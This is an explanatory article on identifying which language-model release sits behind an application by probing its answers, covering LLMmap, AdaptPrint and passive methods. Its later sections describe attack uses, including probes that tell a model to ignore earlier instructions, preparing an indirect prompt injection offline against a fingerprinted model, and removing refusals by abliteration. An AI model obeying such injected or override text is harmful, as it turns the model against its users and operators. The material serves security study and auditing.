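# Model fingerprinting across versions: identifying, attacking and auditing AI models by how they answer probes

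## Model versions, probes and fingerprints

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets during training. Developers replace their models often, and each new version answers some questions differently from the one before. Model fingerprinting uses these differences to work out which model produced an answer. A tester sends prompts chosen for the purpose, called probes, and compares the answers with those of known models. A fingerprint is a pattern in a model's answers or weights that nobody planted and that sets the model apart from others.

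Fingerprinting is useful because most people who use a model see only the text it returns, through a chat window or a company's server. The product may not name the model, or the name may be out of date or false. Companies sometimes withhold the name for ordinary reasons. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) points out that a service that does not name its model can upgrade it freely and is less exposed to attacks that work only on that model.

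### Releases, endpoints and applications

A release, or version, is one fixed set of weights that a developer offers under a name. An endpoint is an address where users send prompts and expect a named model to answer. An application is a product, such as a bank's help chat, that calls an endpoint. Its users may not know which endpoint it calls.

Some model names always refer to the same release, while others are updated to refer to newer ones. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, an ID such as claude-sonnet-4-6 refers to a single set of weights, and an updated model gets a new ID. For some older models, the company also accepts aliases, shorter names that point to the most recent snapshot. Google offers "latest" names, which it switches to each new release after two weeks' notice by email. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists four new snapshots under the name chat-latest between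 early May and early August 2026. An application that uses one of these changing names can switch to a new release without any change to its own code.

An endpoint can also change while the release stays the same. In February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 run about 40% faster for customers of its API, the interface through which programs call a model, without changing the weights. Anthropic warns that updates to its request router, safety classifiers or sampling software occasionally cause small differences in behaviour. When a developer publishes the weights, many companies can host the same release. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) found that prices for a single model differed up to thirtyfold on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to such hosts.

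### How an answer comes about

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The serving software then picks a token, either by always taking the most probable one (greedy decoding) or by drawing one at random according to the probabilities (random sampling). With random sampling, the same prompt can produce different answers.

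A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides every score by the temperature before it computes the probabilities. If a model answers a question "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time at temperature 1, the odds are 9 to 1. At temperature 0.5 the odds become 81 to 1, and at temperature 2 they fall to 3 to 1. Temperature zero means greedy decoding.

An application usually adds more text to the user's message, such as a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the message), documents retrieved from a database, or an instruction to reason step by step. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) calls these additions, together with the sampling settings, the prompting configuration. Outsiders can't see it. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of system prompt explained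 24.4% of the variance in outputs across 288,000 responses from four model families. Even an endpoint without an application may add hidden text. Parikh sent a one-line question through OpenRouter and paid for 12 input tokens on GPT-4o but 1,247 on Grok 4.7.

How much a tester can learn from one answer depends on access:

- With black-box access, the tester sees only the output text. This is the usual situation with applications.
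- With grey-box access, the endpoint also returns log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to tokens.
- With white-box access, the tester has the weights and can examine them directly.

A black-box tester has to ask a yes-or-no question many times to learn that the model answers "yes" 90% of the time, while a grey-box tester can get that figure from a single reply.

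### Why two releases answer differently

The most basic reason models answer differently is that developers train them on different collections of text, which gives them different habits even on trivial questions. Parikh notes that when most models answer a question with "lavender", a model that answers "petrichor" will tend to do so again.

Fine-tuning, a later and smaller round of training on selected examples, turns a general text predictor into an assistant and adds further differences. Developers often take the examples from other companies' models, and traces of the source remain. Pasquini and colleagues found that SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct and openchat_3.5, neither made by OpenAI, identified themselves as OpenAI models. Closely related models can also differ in how they identify themselves. Phi-3-mini identified itself as GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium models correctly answered "Phi".

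Developers also train models to decline harmful requests, and the wording of the refusals varies between releases. For example, Mixtral-8x7B tended to restate the harmful task when refusing, unlike GPT-4o. Harmful requests make good probes because a system prompt rarely changes the refusals.

Releases can also differ in their tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, so the same prompt can reach two models as different token sequences. Many endpoints report how many tokens a prompt contained, which gives the tester another easily obtained clue. However, the count depends on the tokenizer and the text wrapped around the prompt, and either can change within a model family. In *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, Chen (2026) sent 30 texts to Qwen 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 27B. If the two differed only by a fixed hidden prefix, the gap between their token counts would have been constant,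 but it took its most common value for only 54% of the texts.

Numerical precision can make even two copies of the same release answer differently. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed that the outcome depends on the type and number of graphics chips and on the batch size, meaning how many requests the server processes together. Batch size varies with the load on the server. The company Thinking Machines, in an analysis quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), considers this variation the main reason that endpoints give inconsistent answers.

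Rounding errors are tiny and usually matter only when two tokens are almost equally likely. In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. The probability of "Yes" was 0.38, 0.50 or 0.56, depending on the serving software and the chip. Under greedy decoding, this difference is enough to change the answer from "No" to "Yes".

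In a longer answer, one changed token alters everything the model writes after it. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models with greedy decoding in two common 16-bit number formats. The two formats produced different outputs on 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and the task. A tester who requires word-for-word agreement will therefore accuse honest hosts. Comparing how often each answer occurs is safer, as is using probes for which the model's most likely answer is far more probable than any other.

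### The comparison with operating systems

Security testers faced a similar problem with operating systems in the 1990s. Internet standards leave some details open, and each operating system handles them in its own way. The network scanner Nmap exploits these ambiguities by sending up to 16 probes to a machine and recording dozens of attributes of the replies, such as the initial value of the counter that limits how many routers a packet may pass. It then looks for a match in a database of more than 2,600 known fingerprints, according to Nmap's *OS Detection*.

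Pasquini and colleagues applied the idea to language models and named their tool, LLMmap, after Nmap. Much of network fingerprinting has a counterpart for language models. The simplest way to fingerprint a server is banner grabbing, which means asking the software for its name and version. Language models often answer this question wrongly, as SOLAR and Phi-3-mini did, but a consistent wrong answer still helps identify them. Network testers also send malformed packets to see how a system responds. A harmful request or a sentence in two languages can serve the same purpose with a language model.

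Unlike an operating system's replies, which are predictable enough to look up in a table, a language model's answers vary with the sampling and the prompting configuration. A good probe must therefore get different answers from different releases but similar answers from one release under different configurations. Li and colleagues give an example of each kind of failure. A request for a romantic poem can get very different poems from the same model, while nearly every model gives the same answer when asked who won the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics.

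Fingerprinting is active when the observer sends probes to the model. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) defines passive fingerprinting as reading a model's outputs without controlling the prompts.

An owner can also plant a fingerprint by training a secret question-and-answer behaviour into a model, so as to recognise it later. Papers use different names for a planted fingerprint, and *SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls it a watermark. The owner must plant it before release by altering the weights, while a tester can take an ordinary fingerprint from a model that is already public.

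### Three questions about a model

Attackers want to know which release of a model they are facing because many attacks work best on a particular version. Nmap's *Remote OS Detection* describes a defensive use of similar information, in which an administrator scans a network for machines with a known flaw and patches them before anyone exploits it. A company that runs many AI applications could do much the same. Customers want to identify the release to catch model substitution, where a seller serves a different model from the one it named. In closed-set identification, the tester chooses from a fixed list of known models, while open-set identification allows for a model that is not on the list.

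Developers whose product depends on somebody else's endpoint want to know whether the model behind it has changed, and so do researchers who want to repeat an experiment. Change detection requires only earlier answers from the same endpoint, not a catalogue of models, but it does not identify the new model. It may also detect a new system prompt or a new chip when the release is the same. Whether that counts as a change depends on what the customer was promised.

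Owners ask whether a model descends from another when they suspect that a competitor has copied their work, and buyers ask when a vendor presents a model as its own. A model's lineage is its relation to the models it came from, whether through fine-tuning, merging the weights of several models, pruning (removing some weights) or distillation (training on another model's outputs). Shao and colleagues use a narrower definition, under which a derived model must inherit a substantial part of the original's weights. They report that fingerprinting helped to expose a student group at Stanford that had plagiarised the model MiniCPM.

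To identify an exact release, a tester needs probes that distinguish it from closely related models, whereas studying lineage requires features that related models share and unrelated models lack.

### From answers to evidence

Suppose a tester knows that an endpoint runs either release A or release B. In earlier samples, A answered a probe "yes" 90% of the time and B 60% of the time. A "yes" is then 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 times as likely from A as from B, and a "no" is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 times as likely. These are likelihood ratios. If the answers are independent, the tester multiplies the starting odds of A to B by the ratio for each answer to get the updated odds.

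It is easier to add logarithms. In natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat, each "yes" counts 0.405 for A and each "no" counts 1.386 against it. If A is running, the average evidence per answer is

0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 1.386 = 0.226 nats.

Odds of 100 to 1 correspond to ln 100, or 4.6 nats. Starting from even odds, the tester reaches those odds after about 4.6/0.226 ≈ 20 answers on average. If B is running, each answer gives an average of 0.311 nats for B, so about 15 answers are enough.

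Single runs vary a lot around these averages. Sixteen "yes" answers out of 20 favour A by odds of less than 3 to 1, and fifteen favour B. A tester who decides for A at sixteen or more will be wrong about 4% of the time when A is running and about 5% of the time when B is. If the seller promised A and B is a cheap substitute, the 4% is the false-positive rate, the share of honest cases flagged, and the 5% is the false-negative rate, the share of real substitutions missed. These error rates may be acceptable for a customer with one suspicious endpoint, but a tester who checked a thousand honest endpoints would wrongly flag about 40.

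A better probe needs far fewer queries. If B answered "yes" only 10% of the time, each answer would carry 1.76 nats and three would be enough. Parikh measured this effect with the same arithmetic, extended to 94 models and to questions that ask for any single word, such as "Name a bird". Each model's score is the sum of the log probabilities of the observed answers, estimated from how often that model gave those answers before. With forty answers to randomly drawn questions, this method identified the right model 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% by chance. With ten questions, each asked twice, accuracy was 67.5% for a random set and 81.1% for a selected set.

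An unknown system prompt can weaken the evidence instead. Suppose it lowers A's rate of "yes" from 90% to 80%, and the tester unknowingly keeps using the old figures. The average evidence drops to 0.047 nats per answer, and the tester needs about 98 answers instead of 20. Below a rate of about 77%, the average turns negative. The evidence then points to B, and more answers make the wrong conclusion look more certain. A temperature of 2 would cause this, since it lowers A's rate from 90% to 75%. Real system prompts had milder effects in Parikh's tests on 14 models. "You are a helpful assistant." lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 percentage points, and a made-up persona called Ava lowered it by 9 to 16.

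The calculation also depends on the answers being independent. At temperature zero, repeating one probe 20 times usually gives the same answer each time, which is little more evidence than a single answer, so the tester has to use different probes. The list of candidates has to be complete too. If the endpoint runs a third release that always answers "yes", 20 answers will still give odds of more than 3,000 to 1 for A.

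## Identifying the version behind an application

Asking an application which model it runs often produces a wrong answer. Researchers have developed two better approaches. One sends probes chosen to bring out the differences between releases, and the other looks for patterns characteristic of a model in its ordinary output. Both are good at distinguishing different developers' models but less reliable at distinguishing closely related releases.

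### Why asking for the name fails

A model can only report a name from its training text or system prompt, and either can give it the wrong one. *Just Ask* (2026) questioned 41 models and found that 11 (27%) named a developer other than their own. The most common wrong answer was OpenAI, given by five models, including ones from ByteDance, StepFun and the Allen Institute for AI. Baidu's ERNIE named "OpenCore AI". *STEMMA* (2026) likewise found that models with a false identity mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) calls this error self-identification confusion.

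A model can also misidentify itself as another product from the same company. When questioned in the LLMmap study by Pasquini and colleagues, Google's gemma-7b-it answered that it was LaMBDA, an older Google model. Alibaba's Qwen2-7B-Instruct instead named DeepMind.

A model's correct answers about its identity are usually too vague to identify a release. For example, Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-70B both answer "Llama". Only one of the models Pasquini and colleagues tested, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, gave its exact version. The company running the application can also write any name into the system prompt.

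Asking more persistently doesn't help much. In *Invisible Traces*, Bhardwaj and Mishra (2025) automated the questioning. One model wrote the questions, and a second judged the answers and suggested improvements until the target gave a name or the attempts ran out. This identified the right model in 31.6% of simulated applications. The rate was 41% for Llama models and zero for Qwen.

Questions about identity still belong in a larger set of probes, because even a wrong name can help identify a model. Pasquini and colleagues found "Who created you?" the most useful of these questions, since system prompts affected the answer less than they did for "What's your name?".

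### How LLMmap chooses its probes

LLMmap, which Pasquini and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, identifies a release from its answers to eight fixed probes. The method starts from two criteria for a good probe. Let v(q) be the answer of version v to probe q, let s(v(q)) be its answer under prompting configuration s, and let d measure how different two answers are. Then define

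between(q) = average of d(v(q), w(q)) over pairs of versions v and w

within(q) = average of d(s(v(q)), t(v(q))) over pairs of configurations s and t

A good probe makes the first number large and the second small.

Pasquini and colleagues wrote some candidate probes by hand and had ChatGPT generate more in the same style, which gave them a pool of about 50. The probes belong to a few families:

- Some ask about the model's training, such as its cutoff date or the size of its dataset. Models often invent the answer, but different models tend to invent different ones.
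- Some ask who made the model or what it is called.
- Harmful requests draw out each model's way of refusing.
- Questions with an expected answer, such as whether climate change is a serious problem, touch on views that developers train into their models. The replies are about as steady as refusals but longer, so there is more wording to compare.
- Malformed inputs include a greeting that mixes English, French and Spanish. The language of the reply is a clue.

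Some of the probes also tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions, which weakens the system prompt's influence. Adding such an instruction to a question about the model's maker raised accuracy by 4%. Adding it to harmful requests made little difference, because models consistently refuse those anyway.

Pasquini and colleagues chose eight probes from the pool using a greedy search, which adds one probe at a time. The search first trains a classifier on the answers to each candidate probe alone and keeps the probe that gives the highest accuracy. It then pairs that probe with each remaining candidate, keeps the best pair, and continues in the same way until it has eight. Choosing eight probes from 50 takes about 370 training runs, while trying every possible set of eight would take more than 500 million.

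A greedy search can miss the best set, but it accounts for overlap between probes. A second question about the model's maker adds little if the first gives the same information. A probe that is weak on its own can be worth adding if it separates two models that the others confuse. Random strings of characters, for instance, did badly alone but could help in combination. The final eight probes are two questions about identity, two about training, two with an expected answer, one harmful request and the mixed-language greeting.

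### How LLMmap reads the answers

Because a language model may word its answer differently every time, LLMmap uses a trained network to read the answers.

An existing embedding model turns each probe and each answer into a list of 1,024 numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar content. LLMmap joins each probe's list to its answer's list, and a trained layer compresses the result to 384 numbers. A small transformer, the type of network that language models are built on, combines the results for all eight probes into a single list of 384 numbers. It ignores the order of the probes because the order carries no information. The trainable part has about 8 million parameters and takes up about 30 megabytes, small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

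In the closed-set form, a last layer converts the 384 numbers into a score for each known release, and the release with the highest score is the answer. The open-set form omits this layer and uses the 384 numbers as the model's signature. Training on pairs of signatures trains the network to place signatures close together if they come from one release under different configurations, and far apart if they come from different releases.

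The open-set form identifies a target by comparing the target's signature with a database and picking the most similar entry. Anyone can add a new release by collecting its answers under a range of configurations and storing the average signature. The network doesn't need retraining, which matters because new models appear every few weeks.

### What LLMmap achieved on models from 2024

Pasquini and colleagues tested LLMmap on 42 model releases popular in 2024, including three from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and many open models from Google, Meta, Microsoft and others. They simulated applications by combining 60 system prompts with different sampling settings. About a fifth of the applications also used retrieved documents or step-by-step reasoning.

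The researchers split these ingredients in half between training and testing, so no system prompt or template appeared in both. The only sampling setting they shared was temperature zero. The network trained on 75 simulated applications per release. The test therefore measures how well LLMmap handles new configurations of the same kind as those in its training.

The closed-set form identified the version correctly about 90% of the time with three probes and 95.3% of the time with eight. Further probes improved accuracy little. The open-set form reached 91% accuracy on the same releases.

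New releases are a harder and more realistic test. Pasquini and colleagues left each model out of training in turn, added its signature to the database afterwards, and found that LLMmap identified it 81% of the time. They then tried ten newer models that were not used in LLMmap's design, and accuracy was about 82%. Average accuracy was about the same whether training had included other models from the same family (81.4%) or not (82.0%). When the database contains related models, LLMmap can mistake the new model for one of them, and most of the errors on these models were of this kind.

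If a release is not in the database, the nearest match must be wrong. Pasquini and colleagues therefore trained a second classifier to recognise unknown models from the pattern of distances to all stored signatures. It was right 82.3% of the time in a test where half the cases were unknown. In practice, unknown models are probably rarer. If one target in ten were unknown and the classifier made errors at the same rate on known and unknown models, about two thirds of the targets it labelled "unknown" would be known models.

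LLMmap identified 41 of the 42 releases at least 90% of the time. Its clearest failure was Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which it identified only about 85% of the time, mainly because it confused the model with Smaug-Llama-3-70B, Abacus.AI's fine-tuned version of it.

How far fine-tuning moves a model's signature depends on what the training changes. Pasquini and colleagues compared five fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the original. The closest was an "abliterated" version, whose makers had removed its tendency to refuse harmful requests but left its other answers mostly alone. The furthest was UltraMedical, a version trained on medical data, which refused requests in a new style and named OpenAI as its maker. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used LLMmap to look for the parents of 22 derived models. LLMmap ranked the correct parent first for only five of them and in the top three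 for 11.

Other researchers' results with LLMmap vary widely. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of companies that resell access to models, found it 96% accurate at the easier task of checking whether an endpoint ran a particular named model. Bhardwaj and Mishra retrained it on 14 models and got 74.4% accuracy. Their test was harder in one respect, because they trained it on answers generated at temperatures up to 0.5 and tested it on answers generated at higher temperatures.

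### AdaptPrint starts from the target's own answer

LLMmap and similar methods assume that a model answers a fixed probe in roughly the same way in any application. Li and colleagues argue that this assumption fails when the system prompt is much longer than the probe. Their method, AdaptPrint, published in August 2026, looks for the candidate model most likely to have produced a given answer from the target.

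The idea relies on a model usually assigning a higher probability to its own text than other models do. Li and colleagues tested this with four open models from the Llama and Qwen families. They collected 50 answers from each under a system prompt about the software tool Docker, then measured the probability each model assigned to every answer. Each model generally assigned the highest probability to its own answers.

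With a commercial application, the tester can't see these probabilities and has to compare texts instead. AdaptPrint begins by having a separate language model write a question that suits the application, such as a product comparison for a shopping assistant. The question should lead to one main line of reasoning but leave room for differences in wording. AdaptPrint then uses the target's answer in three ways:

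1. In direct probing, every candidate model answers the same question, and AdaptPrint compares the answers with the target's.
2. In continuation probing, AdaptPrint cuts the target's answer at three points and asks each candidate to continue from there. It compares the continuations with what the target actually wrote. The cuts fall at places where a small local model is confident about the next word.
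3. In follow-up probing, the separate language model writes a second question based on the target's answer. The target and the candidates all receive the first question and answer as context, and AdaptPrint compares their replies.

Continuation and follow-up probing give each candidate a long passage of the target's text. This partly makes up for not having the hidden system prompt, because the passage keeps the tone, format and subject that the prompt produced.

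AdaptPrint scores the similarity of two answers by averaging an embedding-based measure of how close they are in meaning and the share of short word sequences they have in common. It adds up the scores for the direct and follow-up answers and the best two of the three continuations, then picks the candidate with the highest total. Each starting question requires two messages to the target and five to each candidate. With three starting questions, the average cost was about $0.044 per target.

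Li and colleagues tested AdaptPrint on 12 target models, each from a different developer, under 18 system prompts. The 27 candidates included the targets and some close relatives, such as GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano. AdaptPrint's first choice was right in 80.6% of cases, and the right model was among its top three in 90.3%. With a single starting question, the first choice was right only 56% to 66% of the time. Of the three strategies, follow-up probing was the most accurate on its own, at 67.6%, but combining all three was more accurate than combining any two.

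The method did worst on Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.5, which often writes very long answers. A long answer contains many word sequences that the text it is compared with lacks, so the overlap score falls even when the content matches. A measure that ignored the extra length identified MiMo correctly in 13 of 18 cases, but reduced accuracy across all models to 32.4%.

### Why earlier methods score so much lower in AdaptPrint's test

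AdaptPrint beat ZeroPrint, the best earlier method, by 32.5 percentage points. ZeroPrint, from *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), makes small changes to its probes and measures how much the answers change. LLMmap came next with 36.6%, far below the 81% to 95% it scored in its own tests. Model Equality Testing, a statistical test of whether two sets of answers come from the same model, came last.

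| Method | Right first choice: 27 candidates, references from one general system prompt | Right first choice: 12 candidates, references from the other system prompts | Probes that a filter judged off-topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 7.5% | 4.2% | 399 of 450 |
| LLMmap | 36.6% | 57.4% | 133 of 144 |
| ZeroPrint | 48.1% | 78.2% | 112 of 180 |
| AdaptPrint | 80.6% | 87.0% | 3 of 54 |

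The choice of reference answers seems to explain much of the gap. In the first comparison, Li and colleagues built the reference fingerprints for the earlier methods with one general system prompt. When Pasquini and colleagues added a new model to LLMmap's database, they averaged its signature over all their training configurations.

In the second comparison, the earlier methods had references from all the other system prompts, and the list of candidates was shorter. ZeroPrint gained 30 points and LLMmap gained 21. AdaptPrint doesn't use stored references, so its gain of 6 points shows roughly how much the shorter list contributed to these gains. Its lead over ZeroPrint shrank to 8.8 points.

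The system prompts were also much longer than those in LLMmap's tests. Ten of the 18 came from public collections of prompts for real services and were, on average, more than eight times as long as the six that Li and colleagues borrowed from LLMmap. Such prompts often confine the assistant to one subject, so a medical assistant, for example, may decline to discuss its training data. The last column of the table comes from a separate test with a filter that some services place in front of a model. The filter flagged nearly all of LLMmap's probes as off-topic.

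Model Equality Testing was designed to check whether two sets of answers match, and here it often gave several candidates the same score.

A tester who can collect reference answers under many realistic system prompts therefore gains less from AdaptPrint than the headline figure suggests. AdaptPrint's main advantages are that it doesn't need answers collected under many system prompts and that its questions look like ordinary use. Li and colleagues also tried it on a public Python chatbot whose operator names GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, and identified the model with two messages. The method assumes that one model writes all the answers, so it would be less reliable on services that send each message to whichever of several models suits it.

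### Identification from ordinary text

Special probes are not always necessary. LLMmap still reached about 90% accuracy when Pasquini and colleagues replaced its usual probes with 30 everyday requests, such as asking for a film recommendation or a list of news websites.

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, tested whether a single ordinary answer is enough to identify the model that wrote it. They gave the same everyday prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each. It identified the source of a new answer 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

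They then altered the texts and retrained the classifier to find out where the information lay:

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy among the five models |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Translated into Chinese by another model | 91.8% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, such as headings and bold text | 73.1% |
| Summarised by another model | 58.1% |
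| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

Much of the signal is in word choice, since the classifier still did well after the researchers shuffled the words. GPT-4o often used "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude often used "according to the text" or "based on". Accuracy also stayed above 90% after another model reworded or translated the answers, so the models must also differ in the content of their answers.

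Sampling settings left little trace in the text. Sun and colleagues were right at most 59.6% of the time when telling greedy decoding from random sampling in one model's answers, against 50% by chance. This helps a tester who wants to identify a model without knowing its settings.

These models answered without the system prompts that applications add. Bhardwaj and Mishra tested passive identification in more realistic conditions, using 14 models and 1,000 simulated applications. They trained a classifier on answers to 5,000 everyday prompts, then tested it on the applications' answers to typical user questions. It was right 70.8% of the time from one answer and 79.4% from ten. LLMmap, which they retrained, was right 74.4% of the time on the same applications. Taking a weighted average of the two methods' probabilities raised accuracy to 86.5%, which suggests that the methods often fail on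 different cases.

When Sun and colleagues also removed Grok from the training data, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. It also tended to attribute Claude's and Gemini's answers to ChatGPT when trained without those models. One possible reason is that developers train on ChatGPT's outputs. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model and a Gemma model on the same ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%.

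### Tracing scam chatbots and attacking agents

Investigators of online fraud often have only a conversation with the scammer to work from, and strange probes could alert the scammer. In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) had a "detective" model hold natural conversations with chatbots built from six base models and 40 system prompts. A simple classifier using word frequencies, punctuation and message length identified the base model 98% of the time from a few turns.

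This test is less demanding than LLMmap's, because it had only six candidates and the same system prompt could appear in both training and test conversations. The result still shows that an investigator can identify the model without suspicious probes, at least when the list of likely models is short.

Knowing that a scammer uses GPT-4o-mini doesn't narrow the search much, because so many people use it. So White and colleagues also trained a model to detect whether two conversations came from the same chatbot, meaning the same base model with the same system prompt. They tested it on system prompts not used in training, and both conversations in each pair came from the same base model.

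They report the results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen matching pair gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-matching pair. Random guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was 0.768 for one pair of conversations and 0.943 with 50 conversations from each chatbot. At one setting with 50 conversations, the method found 76% of the matching pairs and wrongly linked 7% of the non-matching pairs. An investigator comparing thousands of accounts would get many false links at that rate.

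White and colleagues also tried the method on real chatbots. On the customer service assistants of five airlines, it reached an AUC of 0.867 from single pairs of conversations with airline names and flight details removed. They then tested it on conversations between a simulated victim and suspected scammers on Bluesky, Truth Social and WhatsApp. The AUC was 0.96, but fell to 0.81 when they removed messages that scammers had repeated almost word for word. In this test, a match meant only that two conversations came from the same account. Nobody outside the scams knows which models the accounts used, so the researchers couldn't check whether the method would have identified them correctly.

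Some attackers now use AI agents that break into computer systems on their own, and the defender can't simply start a conversation with these agents. *Say Shibboleth* describes a decoy server that requires the agent to write something before continuing. The server might require a description of a planned change before it provides fake passwords. It also requests the model's name as part of a routine connection step.

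If the agent gives a plausible model name, the method accepts it. Otherwise, a classifier examines the agent's writing. The method identified the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. When the researchers told agents to give a false name, the names became useless, but the writing still helped identify the model.

### Telling adjacent releases apart

High accuracy across a mixed list of models may not show how well a method distinguishes neighbouring releases, because most of the models on the list are easy to tell apart. A customer who suspects a switch from one version to the next only needs to know how well the method distinguishes those two versions.

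Sun and colleagues' classifier was 96.3% accurate on four models of similar size from different developers, but only 59.8% accurate on four sizes of Qwen2.5, where chance is 25%. The 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions were the hardest pair to tell apart, with 63.1% accuracy from one answer. A majority vote over 37 answers would raise that to about 95% if the errors were independent and equally common for both models.

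How a model was trained seems to matter more here than its name. The same classifier distinguished the base version of Qwen2.5-7B from its instruction-tuned version 96.8% of the time, even though one is fine-tuned from the other. The four sizes of Qwen2.5 are separate models trained in similar ways. A new release with substantially different fine-tuning should therefore be easier to recognise than a minor update.

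Probes designed to identify models are better at telling closely related ones apart. After training on examples of each model, the closed-set form of LLMmap identified three successive versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct 94%, 95% and 92% of the time. It also separated two variants of Phi-3-medium with different context lengths. When Pasquini and colleagues left each Mistral version out of training and added its signature later, accuracy was 82%, 84% and 79%. They tested only one dated snapshot of each commercial model, so the results don't show whether LLMmap could tell two snapshots of GPT-4o apart.

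Conversation alone can distinguish two models in the same family when they differ greatly in size. White and colleagues used it to tell OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B from GPT-OSS-120B with 95% accuracy. *Real Money, Fake Models* warns that Model Equality Testing can miss a substitution between slightly different versions in the same family because their outputs are too similar.

Regulators may also need to detect changes to a single model, since one that passed a safety review can behave differently after someone changes its system prompt or removes its refusals ("abliteration"). Methods like LLMmap are built to ignore many such changes. In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) found that LLMmap usually labelled an abliterated model as the original. Their method prompts a model for a random sequence of two words, such as "car" and "sun", and runs statistical tests on the result. Models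 are bad at producing random sequences, and how they deviate from randomness depends on the weights, the temperature and the system prompt.

Richardeau and colleagues tested FLIPS on 237 variants of 25 open models. With 32 queries, it identified the exact variant 77% of the time, while an adapted version of LLMmap managed at most 33%. FLIPS was much worse at recognising variants that were not on its list of known ones. When one variant in ten was new, it caught 41% of the new ones, and only 23% of the variants it flagged as new were actually new.

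## What an attacker gains from identifying or comparing versions

An attacker who knows which release an application runs can prepare and test an attack elsewhere before using it. On leaderboards where people vote on anonymous answers, a voter who recognises a model can favour it. An attacker with access to two releases of a model can also compare them, and the differences may expose text that the developer added to or removed from the training data.

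### Preparing an attack out of sight

Programs that search for a working attack usually send a model many variations of a prompt. The target application may limit the number of messages, which slows the search, and its operator may notice. Pasquini and colleagues point out that an attacker who has identified the release can search elsewhere. If the developer has published the weights, the attacker can download a copy and calculate which changes to a prompt bring it closer to working. If not, the attacker can use the developer's API, which typically doesn't limit the number of prompts. The application then receives only the fingerprinting probes and the finished attack.

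Pasquini and colleagues demonstrated both stages on their own computers. They set up HuggingChat, an open-source chat program that can search the web, with Microsoft's Phi-3-mini-128k-instruct and a randomly chosen system prompt. LLMmap sent eight probes and ranked the correct release first. The researchers then used a local copy of the model to prepare an indirect prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material that an application retrieves, and put it in a simulated web page. When HuggingChat retrieved the page during a search, its answer promoted a made-up cryptocurrency.

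The demonstration shows that the two stages can work together, but it was one example with one model. Pasquini and colleagues didn't report a success rate or try an attack prepared for the wrong release, so we can't tell how much the identification contributed.

### When attacks work on several models anyway

Identification is worth less if an attack prepared for one model also works on others. Suppose a prepared attack succeeds with probability p on the release it was made for and with probability q on any other. Let a be the chance that fingerprinting names the right release, and g the chance of guessing it without any probes. Fingerprinting then raises the attacker's chance of success by

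(a − g) × (p − q).

If an attack works 80% of the time on the model it was designed for and 20% of the time on others, an attacker who guesses among ten equally likely models has a 26% chance of success. Fingerprinting with 81% accuracy, which LLMmap achieved on models left out of its training, raises that to 69%. If the attack works 70% of the time on other models, fingerprinting only raises the chance from 71% to 78%. An attacker who can safely try one attack after another gains even less from fingerprinting.

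Measured values of q vary widely. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) prepared text-only attacks on pairs of vision-language models and tried them on 14 others. A single attack could succeed on anywhere from 0% to 100% of harmful requests, depending on the model. There was some evidence that attacks transferred better between models built on the same underlying language model. If that holds generally, an attacker may often need to identify only a model's family, which is easier than identifying the exact release.

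Images designed to make one model comply with harmful requests, by contrast, generally failed on other models in two earlier studies that Gupta and colleagues cite. Their explanation is that a model that accepts images converts each image into internal numbers before its language component uses it, and different models arrange these numbers differently.

Two networks can give the same output for every input but respond differently when their internal numbers are changed. In a simple example, the first network computes w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal list of H numbers and w is a list of weights. The second applies the same rotation to both lists, which leaves the output unchanged. Any change to the input x therefore affects both networks equally. But if the change to the internal numbers that most damages the first network is applied to the second, its effect depends on the rotation.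 For a random rotation, the change is as likely to help as to harm, and the average size of its effect is about √(2/(πH)) times the original, or about 1.2% when H is 4,096.

Real models are not random rotations of each other, and Gupta and colleagues got image attacks to transfer between models whose internal numbers were similarly arranged. But q seems to be low for most image attacks, so knowing the model should help an attacker more with images than with text.

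### Recognising a model in order to vote for it

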